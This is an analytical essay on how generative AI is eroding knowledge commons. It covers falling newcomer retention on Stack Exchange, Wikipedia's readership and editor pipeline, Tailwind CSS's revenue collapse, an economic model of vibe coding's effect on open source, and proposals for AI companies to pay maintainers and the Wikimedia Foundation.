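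Villa's breakdown by subject is suggestive but inconclusive. Mathematics and technology lost the most, and both chatbots and video tutorials are good at explaining them. Villa's comparison also starts from 2016–2019, so it combines several years of competition from video with the years of competition from AI. Villa suspects that AI is the largest cause, alongside social media, apps and changes in Google's search results. That is plausible for the recent fall, but the evidence can't yet separate the effect of chatbots from that of video.

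### Why Wikipedia has lost less than Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's monthly questions fell by 99% between November 2022 and September 2026. Comparing that with an 8% fall in Wikipedia's page views exaggerates the difference, because page views measure reading rather than contributions. The nearest Wikipedia equivalent to asking a question is editing, and the number of active editors on English Wikipedia is close to its 2009 level.

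When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the site loses both the question and its answer. Wikipedia editors don't need a reader's question to begin work, and may start because of a new book, a death in the news or a badly written paragraph. They can still have a reason to improve an article even if thousands of readers get their facts elsewhere, at least as long as they care more about the subject than about the size of the audience.

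Editors also create work for one another, as when one adds a paragraph, another corrects it, and a third objects on the talk page. Stack Overflow's experts depend instead on a supply of new problems, and chatbots have cut off much of it.

The subjects people look up may also help Wikipedia keep its readers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) examined the most-viewed English article of each month since 2015. Of these articles, 46% were about prominent people, 31% about films and television, and 14% about events such as the World Cup. Early chatbots had little information about recent deaths or new films. Current ones can search the web, where they often find Wikipedia, so this protection is weaker than it was in 2023.

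### How a loss of editors could come later

Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, so a smaller audience could eventually mean fewer editors. The Foundation estimates that the site has 1.5 billion monthly readers, counting each device as a reader, and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. Seets and colleagues cite a broader count of more than 600,000 accounts with at least one edit in the past 30 days.

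The effect would be slow, because most of this year's editors were already editing last year. Suppose that an edition has 40,000 editors, that a fifth of them leave each year, and that 8,000 recruits replace them. If readership drops once by 8% and recruitment drops with it, 7,360 people join the next year:

40,000 − 8,000 + 7,360 = 39,360

The edition has lost 8% of its readers but only 1.6% of its editors, and ordinary fluctuations could hide such a small drop in editors. If readership then stays level, the number of editors falls gradually towards 36,800, 8% below where it started. If readership instead falls by 8% every year, after five years the edition has lost 34% of its readers and 16% of its editors, and it will keep losing editors even if readership stops falling.

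These turnover rates are invented, and the real effect depends on which readers leave. Someone who only wanted a mountain's height was probably never going to edit, but someone who reads a whole article and notices a mistake might. If AI mainly replaces quick lookups, recruitment will fall by less than readership. It will fall by more if AI also draws away the curious and careful readers who would have become editors. Existing editors might also leave sooner if they feel that fewer people read their work.

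A shortage of administrators would take even longer to develop, because communities choose them from experienced editors. The Foundation already warns in its plan that the most active administrators and other volunteers with special permissions are not being replaced fast enough. But volunteers have made the same complaint for years, so a shortage would not by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

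## How newcomers become core contributors

Core contributors usually start with small tasks, such as asking a basic question or correcting a date, and AI now does much of this work. On two Stack Exchange sites about AI and data science, the share of newcomers still active after a year has nearly halved since ChatGPT's release, while very active users were about as likely to stay as before. A commons can therefore lose the newcomers who would have become experts well before it runs short of current experts.

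### From small tasks to trusted roles

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Étienne Wenger coined the term "legitimate peripheral participation" for the way people learn a craft by doing minor but real parts of it alongside people who know it well. Apprentices to the West African tailors they described began with hems and buttons and learned to cut cloth much later, because a bad cut ruins the material. The beginner's work is peripheral because little depends on it, and legitimate because the shop needs it and the others accept the beginner as one of them.

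On Stack Overflow, a newcomer might ask a simple question, return with a harder one and eventually answer someone else's. Each upvote on an answer earns ten reputation points. At 2,000 points a user can edit other people's posts without approval, and at 3,000 they can vote to close questions. Smirnova, Reitzig and Sorenson followed about 30,400 users over nine years to see how unknown people gained status. At first, status depended on a record of performance that others could easily judge, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

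A Wikipedia editor might begin by fixing a typo and then add a missing source. After four days and ten edits, an account on the English edition can publish a new article directly. The editor may later patrol other people's changes, learn the policies by arguing about them and, often after years, ask the community for administrator rights.

Open-source projects often label easy tasks "good first issues". A newcomer picks one, such as clarifying a confusing error message, and submits a fix. A maintainer asks for changes and then accepts the fix. After many accepted fixes, the maintainers may trust the newcomer to review other people's code and finally to approve it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes this route as an "onion model", in which people move inwards from passive user to active user, occasional contributor and core developer.

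All three paths depend on established members noticing the beginner. *What we're no longer seeing*, a post from stdlib, a project that builds mathematical software for JavaScript, calls the first public question a form of initiation. When someone got stuck and asked for help, the beginner and the maintainers found out about each other. A beginner who gets help from a chatbot instead may become a capable user without any maintainer hearing of them.

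### Newcomers on seven Stack Exchange sites

In *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*, a preprint from August 2026, Du, Li and colleagues at Beijing Normal University tested whether AI interrupts this path. They followed seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which also includes Stack Overflow, from 2016 to 2025. The sites share a reputation system, moderation tools and an interface, but cover different kinds of knowledge.

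The team's measure of exposure to AI was the type of knowledge, rather than the number of people on each site who used a chatbot. They grouped the sites by how easily a machine could produce an answer and a user could check it. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives the results:

| Sites | Newcomers still active after a year, before ChatGPT | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
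| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

The near-halving therefore applies only to the two sites with the most code. Du and colleagues describe a gradient, with larger losses where knowledge is easier to turn into checkable answers. The losses follow that gradient in percentage points (5.5, 3.0 and 1.8), but in relative terms the science sites lost no more than cooking and travel did.

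AI may not explain all of the halving either. If retention on the code-heavy sites had fallen by the same proportion as on Cooking and Travel, it would have dropped from 11.5% to about 8.5%. Instead it fell to 6.0%, roughly 30% lower. This rough comparison probably understates AI's effect, because people also ask chatbots about cooking and travel.

The share of newcomers who stayed fell, which suggests that AI did not draw away only people who wanted one quick answer and would never have come back. If it had, the remaining newcomers would have been more committed on average, and a larger share of them would have stayed. People may still post the occasional question that a chatbot got wrong, but take most of their other questions to the chatbot. Evidence from Stack Overflow fits this explanation. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, posting fell less among first-time posters than among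 people who had posted a few times before.

Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that AI "shapes who returns more than who first arrives", partly because the share of askers who were posting for the first time fell by similar amounts in all three groups. But that share doesn't measure how many newcomers arrived. Activity on the code-heavy sites fell by about 80% from its 2020 peak, so far fewer newcomers must have arrived. If arrivals fell by the same 80% and the share of newcomers who lasted a year halved, the number who lasted a year fell by about 90%. Some of that loss came before ChatGPT.

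Established users changed much less. On the code-heavy sites, the share of people with at least ten recorded interactions who were still active a year later fell from 57.7% before ChatGPT to 54.1% after it, which was not a statistically significant change. Among those with only one or two interactions, the share fell from 9.5% to 6.2%. The core still shrank, because too few newcomers were replacing the members who left through normal turnover. In a diagram of who answered whom on Data Science, SmarterArticles counts 70 people in the connected core in 2019 and four in 2024.

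The code-heavy sites also became more divided. Their modularity, which is higher when people deal mostly with others in their own cluster, rose by 0.085 on the team's main estimate and by 0.158 on an alternative one. Du and colleagues call this "structural closure", meaning that regulars keep talking to one another while their links to other groups weaken. It did not happen on Cooking and Travel, which lost about 40% of their activity. But networks with few links tend to break into clusters, so an 80% loss of activity could have produced part of the change without anyone becoming more inward-looking. A takeover by a few very busy users is a less likely explanation, since connections became more evenly spread on the code-heavy sites.

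### Wikipedia's paradox of participation

AI can also give newcomers work that is too difficult for them. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used AI models to edit. They found what they call a participation paradox, in which AI makes it easier to start contributing but requires more of the people who do.

Without AI, a new editor who wants a Wikipedia article about a local musician would find it hard to write. Most people would begin with something smaller and learn the rules as others corrected them. With a chatbot, the same editor can have a complete draft in a minute. They must then decide whether the sources exist and support the text, whether the tone is neutral, and whether the musician meets Wikipedia's standard for having an article. These judgements take experience, and if the newcomer gets them wrong, others will probably delete the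 work.

Experienced editors in the study, by contrast, knew which parts of the AI's output broke Wikipedia's rules. They corrected those parts and got a better reception from other editors. They used AI to find sources, fix formatting and take on kinds of work they had not done before. Experienced editors were also the main users of an AI translation tool on Korean Wikipedia.

Zhou and colleagues argue that AI therefore breaks the path that Lave and Wenger described, by moving beginners from minor tasks straight to editorial judgement. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence about newcomers is thin. Only four of the 16 participants had edited for less than two years, and one of those had already made more than 5,300 edits. All 16 had used AI, so the interviews offer no comparison with similar beginners who hadn't. Wikipedia had also begun rejecting more work from good newcomers long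 before chatbots, so AI may be adding to an existing problem more than creating a new one.

### Beginner tasks in open source

Programmers are giving AI the kinds of work that projects have traditionally given to beginners. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared how core and occasional contributors use coding agents, AI systems that can carry out programming tasks largely on their own. Both groups mostly gave them documentation and testing, and rarely gave them performance tuning or changes to the way a program is built. If a maintainer can have an agent write missing documentation in minutes, they have less reason to leave it for a newcomer who may need an hour of guidance. But the study did not measure how many tasks are left for beginners.

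*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) predicts that agents could take over good first issues and hackathon tasks, two ways quantum-computing projects find future maintainers. Newcomers who complete those tasks with AI may also learn less from them. The article cites a randomized study of developers learning an unfamiliar Python library, in which those who had AI help later scored lower on comprehension and debugging. A newcomer could therefore have many accepted fixes but lack the understanding that such a record used to indicate.

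Teaching also becomes harder. Reviewers used to be able to tell from beginners' mistakes what the beginners had misunderstood. Afroz and colleagues quote one mentor who used to enjoy reviewing flawed first attempts because the people who made them were trying to learn. The mentor now describes the job as "free work for robots".

The same team looked for the effects in 294 widely used projects. They forecast how each measure would have developed without the spread of AI-assisted contributions in 2025 and compared the forecast with what happened. The acceptance rate for pull requests from one-time contributors was 18% below the forecast. This doesn't show that maintainers turned away more promising beginners, because many of the extra submissions came from people using AI to send in code they did not understand, and it is sensible to accept fewer submissions when the code is worse. But genuine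 newcomers are at risk because maintainers can no longer easily distinguish them from these contributors, and some projects have responded by restricting contributions from outsiders.

Direct evidence of a shrinking supply of newcomers is harder to find. In a 2026 FOSDEM talk, *The AI Shockwave in Open Source Communities*, Allen warned that early signs of newcomers' engagement were dropping across open source, "sometimes sharply", but the talk's summary gives no figures. A fall in beginners' questions would also be ambiguous evidence, since some people who ask a chatbot instead may still go on to submit code.

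### AI as a mentor

AI could help newcomers too. A chatbot answers immediately, however basic the question, and can explain a large codebase to someone who would otherwise give up. Afroz and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI made programmers more productive, especially less experienced ones.

*Revolutionizing Newcomers' Onboarding Process in OSS Communities* (2025) proposes an AI mentor because the experts who guide newcomers are often too busy to reply quickly. Participants in the study found the mentor useful, which is encouraging, but newcomers who find it useful may not still be contributing a year later.

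Shan and Qiu found that AI helped people on Stack Overflow write clearer answers and post more of them, though heavy reliance on it could reduce participation. The University of Florida's report on the work presents it as a case for moderated use instead of a ban. The study covers people who already answer questions, so it provides little evidence about whether beginners would stay. It also describes AI's effect on people who used it to contribute, and that effect can be positive even while many more people use AI instead of visiting the site.

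How newcomers use AI probably matters. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* recommends that they work out their own approach before asking for code, use AI's comments to revise it, and later do a similar task unaided to check what they have learned. A project can ask newcomers to do this, but cannot easily enforce it when they work from home.

### Experts leaving Stack Overflow

In July 2026, TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reported that the most skilled contributors were "leaving in droves", based on *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland. Ching's results are less dramatic, and TechRadar offers no evidence for the exponential decay in its headline.

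Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to the university's announcement, reproduced in The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, less established contributors tended to leave first. After 2022, high-reputation users began leaving at a faster rate and steadily closed the gap, while departures among the others did not accelerate in the same way. The announcement does not give either group's departure rate, so it does not show how many experts left.

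Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression". When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, readers find it harder to recognise real expertise, and people who spent years acquiring it get less credit. As Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* puts it, these experts are leaving because a chatbot's answer looks much like theirs, not because they can't compete with it. If that is right, newcomers should suffer too, because they need a visible record of good answers to gain status.

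Departure dates alone cannot show why long-standing contributors left. Experts had fewer questions to answer after ChatGPT's release, and some had lost trust in the company years before. Either could have made them stop contributing.

Other research points to larger losses among less expert users. Sanatizadeh, Lu and colleagues found in *Engagement or entanglement?* that generative AI reduced questions and answers from people with lower expertise on a leading question-and-answer site. This is compatible with Ching's result, because experts can leave faster than they used to and still be more likely to stay than beginners. It is also compatible with the stable retention that Du and colleagues found, because they studied different sites and counted anyone with ten interactions as highly active, a much lower threshold than a high reputation on Stack Overflow.

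### How quickly the core shrinks

The size of a core depends on how many people join it and how long they stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 newcomers arrive each year, 1% of them eventually join the core, and core members stay for eight years on average. The core then gains 100 people a year and settles at 800 members, because at that size an eighth of them, also 100 people, leave each year.

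Now suppose that the number of newcomers halves. The core gains only 50 people a year and will eventually settle at 50 × 8 = 400. But most of the existing members are still there, and they leave gradually:

core after t years = 400 + 400 × e^(−t/8)

After two years the core still has about 710 members, a loss of 11% that an observer could mistake for a bad patch. After eight years it has about 550. The table compares this with a case in which recruitment holds up but members stay for only six years, and with a case in which both things happen:

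| | At the start | After 2 years | After 8 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many newcomers | 800 | 710 | 550 | 400 |
| Members stay 6 years instead of 8 | 800 | 740 | 650 | 600 |
| Both | 800 | 660 | 430 | 300 |

The calculation leaves out the time newcomers take to reach the core. If that takes three years, everyone who will join the core in that time has already arrived, so halving the number of newcomers today would not affect the core for three years. The calculation also assumes that 1% of newcomers always join. If the missing half were people who would never have contributed much, 2% of the rest might join and the core would stay at 800. The fall in newcomer retention on the code-heavy Stack Exchange sites suggests that that scenario is too optimistic for those sites.

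Cores with faster turnover shrink sooner. On those same sites, slightly more than half of the highly active users remained a year later, which implies an average stay of about two years. With a two-year stay, halving recruitment shrinks the core by about a third within two years, instead of 11%.

A large and busy group of core contributors mainly reflects how well a project recruited in the past. Recruitment problems appear earlier in the number of newcomers still active after a year and the number who gain a trusted role each year. The fall in new registrations across the Wikimedia projects is a similar early warning, even though the number of active editors on English Wikipedia has held up.

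## Attention, money and the reasons to contribute

People keep contributing to a commons if they get something in return, and many of the rewards depend on users visiting the project's site. AI lets people use the work without visiting. The company behind Tailwind CSS, a free tool for designing web pages, lost most of its revenue while use of the tool kept growing. An economic model predicts that open source will shrink for the same reason, but the predicted loss depends heavily on how many maintainers rely on visitors. AI companies have begun to pay some commons operators, but little of that money reaches volunteers.

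### How contributors and operators are repaid

A programmer whose free library becomes popular may get a better job, consulting work or customers for a paid version. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that most of these benefits begin when someone reads the documentation, reports a bug or asks a public question. That person learns who maintains the library and what else the maintainer offers. This doesn't happen when an AI agent installs the library for a user.

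Stack Overflow's reputation system has the same weakness. A chatbot can give someone a fact from an old answer, but the person who wrote the answer gets no vote and doesn't find out that it helped.

Operators depend on visitors too. The Wikimedia Foundation has long relied on small donations from readers, which it asks for on Wikipedia's pages. Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026), an account of a discussion organised by the Swiss Wikimedia association, warns that Wikipedia could become an "invisible layer" that AI companies use heavily and people rarely visit. That would hurt both editors and fundraisers. Sponsors of open-source projects also pay partly to be seen. On the forum of Django, a framework for building websites, a contributor asked *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* and worried that fewer visits to the documentation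 would weaken the project's pitch to companies. The contributor had no traffic figures for Django, so the worry is reasonable but unconfirmed.

Other reasons to contribute do not disappear when readers turn to chatbots. Some programmers maintain open-source software as part of a salaried job. Others wrote a tool because they needed it, and publish it because doing so takes little extra effort. Many people edit Wikipedia because they enjoy a subject or dislike seeing it described wrongly.

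### Tailwind CSS

Tailwind CSS is a free framework that gives programmers ready-made styles for web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, earns money from commercial products. On January 6, 2026, the company laid off three of its four engineers, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reported that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained.

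The founder, Adam Wathan, explained the layoffs while turning down a contributor's proposal to add a version of the documentation designed for language models. In comments that Willison (2026) quoted on a programming blog, Wathan wrote that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, although Tailwind was more popular than ever, and that revenue was down close to 80%. He said that the documentation was the only way people found out about the paid products, and that he saw "no correlation" between making Tailwind easier to use and making its development sustainable.

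Koren and colleagues found the same split in public data. Weekly downloads of Tailwind from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, kept rising while questions about it on Stack Overflow declined. The decline in questions adds little evidence, because questions fell for almost every subject. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since automated systems download a package again each time they rebuild a website.

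Lost visits explain only part of the lost revenue. If the 40% fall in visits and the 80% fall in revenue cover roughly the same period, the company kept 60% of its visits and 20% of its revenue, so each remaining visit brought in a third as much as before. AI may have hurt sales more directly, because it can generate page components like those Tailwind Labs sells. Competition or an ageing product line could also have contributed. Wathan blames AI, and he knows the accounts better than anyone outside the company, but the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

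Help came quickly. On January 8, the web-hosting company Vercel, Google AI Studio, the AI app builder Lovable and two other companies promised to sponsor Tailwind, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Tailwind was famous enough for its troubles to make the news within a day, but most projects in the same position would not get such a response.

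### A model of open source under vibe coding

Koren and three other economists asked what happens when many maintainers lose their visitors at once. They studied vibe coding, in which a person instructs an AI agent to build software. The agent selects and combines existing packages, and the person reads little of the code or documentation. The economists modeled how users and developers respond to each other.

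A user first picks a package, according to its quality and how well it suits the task, and then decides whether to work with it directly or through AI. The share of users who choose AI is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ is the productivity of AI-mediated use compared with direct use, and θ measures how readily people switch between the two. If AI-mediated and direct use are equally productive, half of users choose AI. With θ = 3, that share reaches 70% when AI is about a third more productive.

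A developer has to do the work of building a program before knowing how good it will be. Publishing it takes further work on packaging, documentation and upkeep. Each user brings the developer some reward in money, reputation or career prospects, so the developer publishes only if the program is good enough to attract the users who would justify that further work. People keep starting projects until the expected gain only just justifies the work of building one, which economists call free entry.

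Existing software is also an ingredient in new software, so anything that makes packages easier to use makes development cheaper. Koren and colleagues assume that software contributes a third of the input to making more software (β = 1/3) and programmers' work contributes the rest. If AI handles 70% of use, the cost of development becomes

(1 − v)^(β/θ) = 0.3^(1/9) ≈ 0.875

of what it was, a saving of about 12%.

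In the short run, programmers get this saving while users still visit the projects they depend on. More people start projects, but the number of published packages stays the same. There are as many users as before, and each brings developers the same reward, so the total reward makes publishing worthwhile for only the same number of developers. The extra competition keeps weaker packages off the market, and the average quality of published packages rises slightly.

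In the long run, users also go through AI. Koren and colleagues assume that only direct users are worth anything to a developer, so if 70% of users switch, the average reward per user falls by 70%. Cheaper development cannot make up for that. To keep as many people starting projects as before, the reward must stay at or above

(1 − v)^0.1 = 0.3^0.1 ≈ 0.89

of its old level. It can therefore fall by about 11%.

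The table gives the results for v = 0.7 and the paper's preferred values of θ, β, σ (1.5) and γ (3). The parameter σ measures how readily users swap one package for another, and γ determines how rare outstanding projects are. The percentages are new calculations from Koren and colleagues' formulas.

| | Short run: only developers use AI to build | Long run: users also go through AI |
|---|---|---|
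| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| User welfare | +5% | −36% |

User welfare in the model means how useful the available software is to people, including the convenience of AI. It falls in the long run even though AI makes each package about 49% more useful, because people have far fewer packages to choose from and those packages are slightly worse. The feedback that helped open source grow then works in reverse, because having fewer good packages makes new software more expensive to build, which discourages even more developers.

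### Does open source depend on visitors?

The 70% fall in published packages follows almost directly from the assumption that a user who goes through AI brings the developer nothing. Several programmers reject this assumption. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, argues that economists have mistaken open source for a business model when it is a way for communities to develop software. On this view, Tailwind Labs was subsidising a free project from a related business, and open source can survive if that business fails. The blog post *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* similarly objects that earning money from users' engagement is far from how open source works.

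Koren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They let a share of the reward come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or contracts with large companies. A maintainer's salary and the pleasure of the work would have the same effect. If AI-mediated users bring in nothing, at least 84% of the reward must come from such sources to keep as many people starting projects as before. They consider this demanding. They cite a 2024 survey that put organisations' contributions to open source at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time, but say that such funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source.

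Users can be better off even below that threshold. Under the same formulas, they gain once a little more than a third of the reward is independent of how they use the software, because AI's convenience then outweighs the loss of choice. The next table shows how much this and other assumptions matter. It keeps AI's share of use at 70%, and all its figures are again new calculations from the model.

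| Assumption | Packages published | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own values | −70% | −36% |
| Half of the reward does not depend on visits | −35% | +14% |
| Users can easily swap packages (σ = 2.5, γ = 5) | −70% | −8% |
| Users find packages hard to swap (σ = 1.2, γ = 2.4) | −70% | −50% |
| AI also halves the cost of publishing and upkeep | −40% | −17% |

The value of σ is the weakest of the borrowed numbers. Nobody has directly estimated how readily programmers swap one open-source package for another, so Koren and colleagues took a figure from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. They argue that packages are harder to swap than games, which would make the true loss larger. That is plausible for a database that a company has spent years building around, but less so for small utilities, where a programmer can often choose among several packages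 that do the same job or ask an AI to write the few lines needed.

The last row of the table concerns something the model leaves out. In the model, AI lowers the cost of building a program but not the cost of publishing and maintaining it. In practice, core contributors already give much of their documentation and testing to coding agents, so maintenance should take less work too. The reduction may be smaller than it looks, though, because maintainers also have to deal with more poor submissions made with AI.

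The evidence on AI's productivity gains, from which Koren and colleagues derived θ, is mixed too. They relied on field experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' output by 26% to 56%. *Vibe Coding*, a research review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), compares the 26% figure with a randomised trial in which experienced developers using early-2025 tools took 19% longer. The review suggests that the gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. If that holds for current tools, AI will make projects easier to start but not much easier to maintain. However, the tools have improved greatly since those experiments, and larger gains would reduce the long-run losses the model predicts.

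Maintainers of the most important packages also seem to use AI less than the model assumes, at least openly. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 code repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of recorded changes with an explicit sign of AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share must be higher, because many programmers leave no such sign. But if these maintainers do use AI less than other people, they get less of the saving and still lose visitors.

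Some packages have few visitors to lose. Koren and colleagues note that a package deep inside other software may have millions of indirect users who have never heard of it. AI changes little for the maintainers of such packages, who were often badly paid already. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the internet relied on. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) report in *Mining the commons* that OpenSSL was then receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. The losses in the model would therefore fall mostly on projects that people visit directly, such as Tailwind, and the older problem of neglected infrastructure would remain roughly unchanged.

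Whitacre cites OpenClaw, an AI agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding, as evidence that open source is thriving. Within three months it became the 14th most popular project on GitHub. Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, according to Michels and colleagues, so a popular free project can still lead to a job. But GitHub stars measure attention, which Koren and colleagues found is extremely unequal in open source. Only 10.3 million of GitHub's roughly 125 million repositories have ever received a star. Rewards could therefore be falling for nearly everyone else despite OpenClaw's success.

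No study has yet observed the long-run decline that the model predicts, but some evidence supports its first step. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a press article, reports that Koren's team ran experiments with six coding models and found that the packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This doesn't show whether those maintainers then give up, which probably depends on whether they sell add-ons or code for fun.

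### More code, few more releases

The model's short-run predictions are easier to check, because AI has already changed how programmers work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used AI coding tools. The study covered more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using developers from the previous year avoided the common problem that people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

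The effects grew with each generation of tools. Software that completes a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or recorded sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But with all three kinds of tool, developers worked on only about 50% more projects and put out only about 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

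Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the new code, fit it into the program and decide that it is ready. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. At a single stage of the work, their formula becomes

growth in output = [s × A^(−3) + (1 − s)]^(−1/3)

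where A is the factor by which AI multiplies the incoming material and s is the weight of that material in the result. Suppose that s is one half. Doubling the amount of code then raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. However much code arrives, the gain never goes above 26% unless the people at that stage can do more, or AI takes over part of their work.

They also found that new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet each month's new apps, taken together, got no more use in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

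These results broadly match the model's short-run outcome. People start more software, but most of the extra software attracts few users. The comparison is loose because a release may be a new version of an old package, and most programs in app stores are not open source. The flat usage figures cover newly launched apps, so they do not contradict the rising downloads of established packages such as Tailwind. New apps may also need more than three months to attract users.

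For volunteer projects, the bottleneck matters more than the usage figures, because reviewing code is less visible and less rewarding than writing it.

### Scraping and paid access

AI companies also use the commons by collecting its contents in bulk to train models and answer questions. Khattar and Kostakis report that the bandwidth used to download images, video and sound from the Wikimedia projects rose by 50% from January 2024, and that scraping programs accounted for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. These programs cost more to serve than readers do because they also request pages hardly anyone reads, which the central servers must supply individually. Most readers want popular pages, and the Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of those on servers near them.

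So the Foundation's costs rise while fewer readers donate. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping and use Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service. Companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon now have agreements with the Foundation.

Under these contracts, companies pay mainly for a fast, reliable feed in a tidy format, since Wikipedia's licence already lets them copy the articles. The Foundation can't charge much more than it would cost a company to collect and clean the material itself, although it can raise that cost by blocking or slowing abusive scrapers.

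Khattar and Kostakis accept that heavy commercial users should pay, but find the present agreements uncomfortably close to a private takeover. They worry mainly about dependence, because if a handful of AI companies supply a large part of the budget, one of them could influence the Foundation's priorities by threatening to leave. They propose limiting the share that any one company or industry may provide, and want some of the money reserved for smaller language editions, community governance and support for contributors.

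They also propose a broader settlement in which large users take on long-term obligations. AI companies would pay through contracts and a levy based on use. Governments and international bodies would treat projects such as Wikipedia as public infrastructure and help fund them, and charities would replace short grants with lasting support. Because the licence permits free copying, a levy would need either a new law or the companies' consent. Public money could also bring political pressure, so the limit on any single source of income would matter there too.

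Stack Overflow sells access too. In 2024 the company reached agreements with Google and OpenAI, which some users protested. Contributors still own what they wrote, but they have licensed it for anyone to reuse, so the company doesn't have to share the income with them.

### The argument about enclosure

Williams interprets this relationship more harshly, comparing it to enclosure. Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners fenced off common land and turned it into private property, and many commoners lost the rights they lived on. Williams argues that AI lets companies do something similar with knowledge by turning shared work into private wealth on a scale that was never practical before, and that it also damages the communities that produced the work by flooding them with junk.

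The argument about wealth rests partly on the gap between the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for and the low billions that, by Williams's estimate, are returning to the people whose writing trained the models. Most of that is Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion over books, which went to the book trade and not to people who edit encyclopedias or answer programming questions. Williams also cites an analysis which found that if companies had to pay for the labour that went into training material, it would be the largest cost of building a major model. This measures what the material would cost to produce, but doesn't settle what share of a model's value the writers ought to receive.

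Villagers could not use a field once it was fenced, whereas a Wikipedia article stays online after a company copies it. Williams acknowledges that the two kinds of enclosure do not work identically. The comparison fits attention better than knowledge, because AI companies have drawn away some of Wikipedia's visitors.

Whether this amounts to theft depends on what contributors agreed to. They chose licences that allow commercial use, and many wanted their work to spread as widely as possible. But when they chose those licences, wide use of the work usually also brought readers to the project. Khattar and Kostakis call mass scraping legal but unfair, because contributors cannot permit public uses of their work and refuse corporate ones.

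### Paying maintainers by use

Koren and colleagues prefer a scheme modelled on Spotify. AI companies could count the packages their coding agents install and divide part of their subscription income among the maintainers. If an AI-mediated user brought a maintainer as much as a direct user does, the main loss in their model would disappear. When 70% of use goes through AI, the payment per AI-mediated user would have to be at least 84% of what a direct user is worth to keep as many people starting projects as before.

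Koren and colleagues estimate that developing open-source software costs about a thousandth of what it is worth to its users, so the payments need not be large compared with the benefits. But it is hard to make companies pay for packages they can use for free. Whitacre once suggested a similar charge on the bills of cloud-computing firms, and learned from talking to a few of them how difficult it is to get companies to agree. He also notes that many musicians are unhappy with Spotify, and quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that payments will ever satisfy people unless they are made compulsory through a tax.

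Counting installations would create its own problems. Developers could split one package into ten to collect more often, or publish packages mainly for agents to find. Most of the money would go to the few most widely used projects. Koren and colleagues count 840,419 JavaScript repositories published on npm, but only 392,828 JavaScript projects that any other project has ever depended on.

Other schemes do not rely on counting. Whitacre favours and helps run the Open Source Pledge, whose member companies promise to pay maintainers, and the Open Source Endowment. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund uses public money to pay for work on important software. These schemes can support a little-known package, but someone has to choose the recipients, and most projects will receive nothing.

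The payments differ most in who receives them:

| Payment | Who receives it | What volunteers get |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Enterprise contracts | The Wikimedia Foundation | Servers, software and staff support, but no pay for editing |
| Stack Overflow's data agreements | The company | No share of the income |
| Sponsorship of Tailwind | Tailwind Labs | Continued work by its paid staff |
| Pledge, endowment and public funds | Selected maintainers and projects | Direct pay for some maintainers |
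| Payment by use (proposed) | Maintainers of packages that agents install | Pay for maintainers, but not automatically for people who report bugs or answer questions |
| Levy on AI companies (proposed) | Projects such as Wikipedia | Support for contributors, if the projects reserve money for it |

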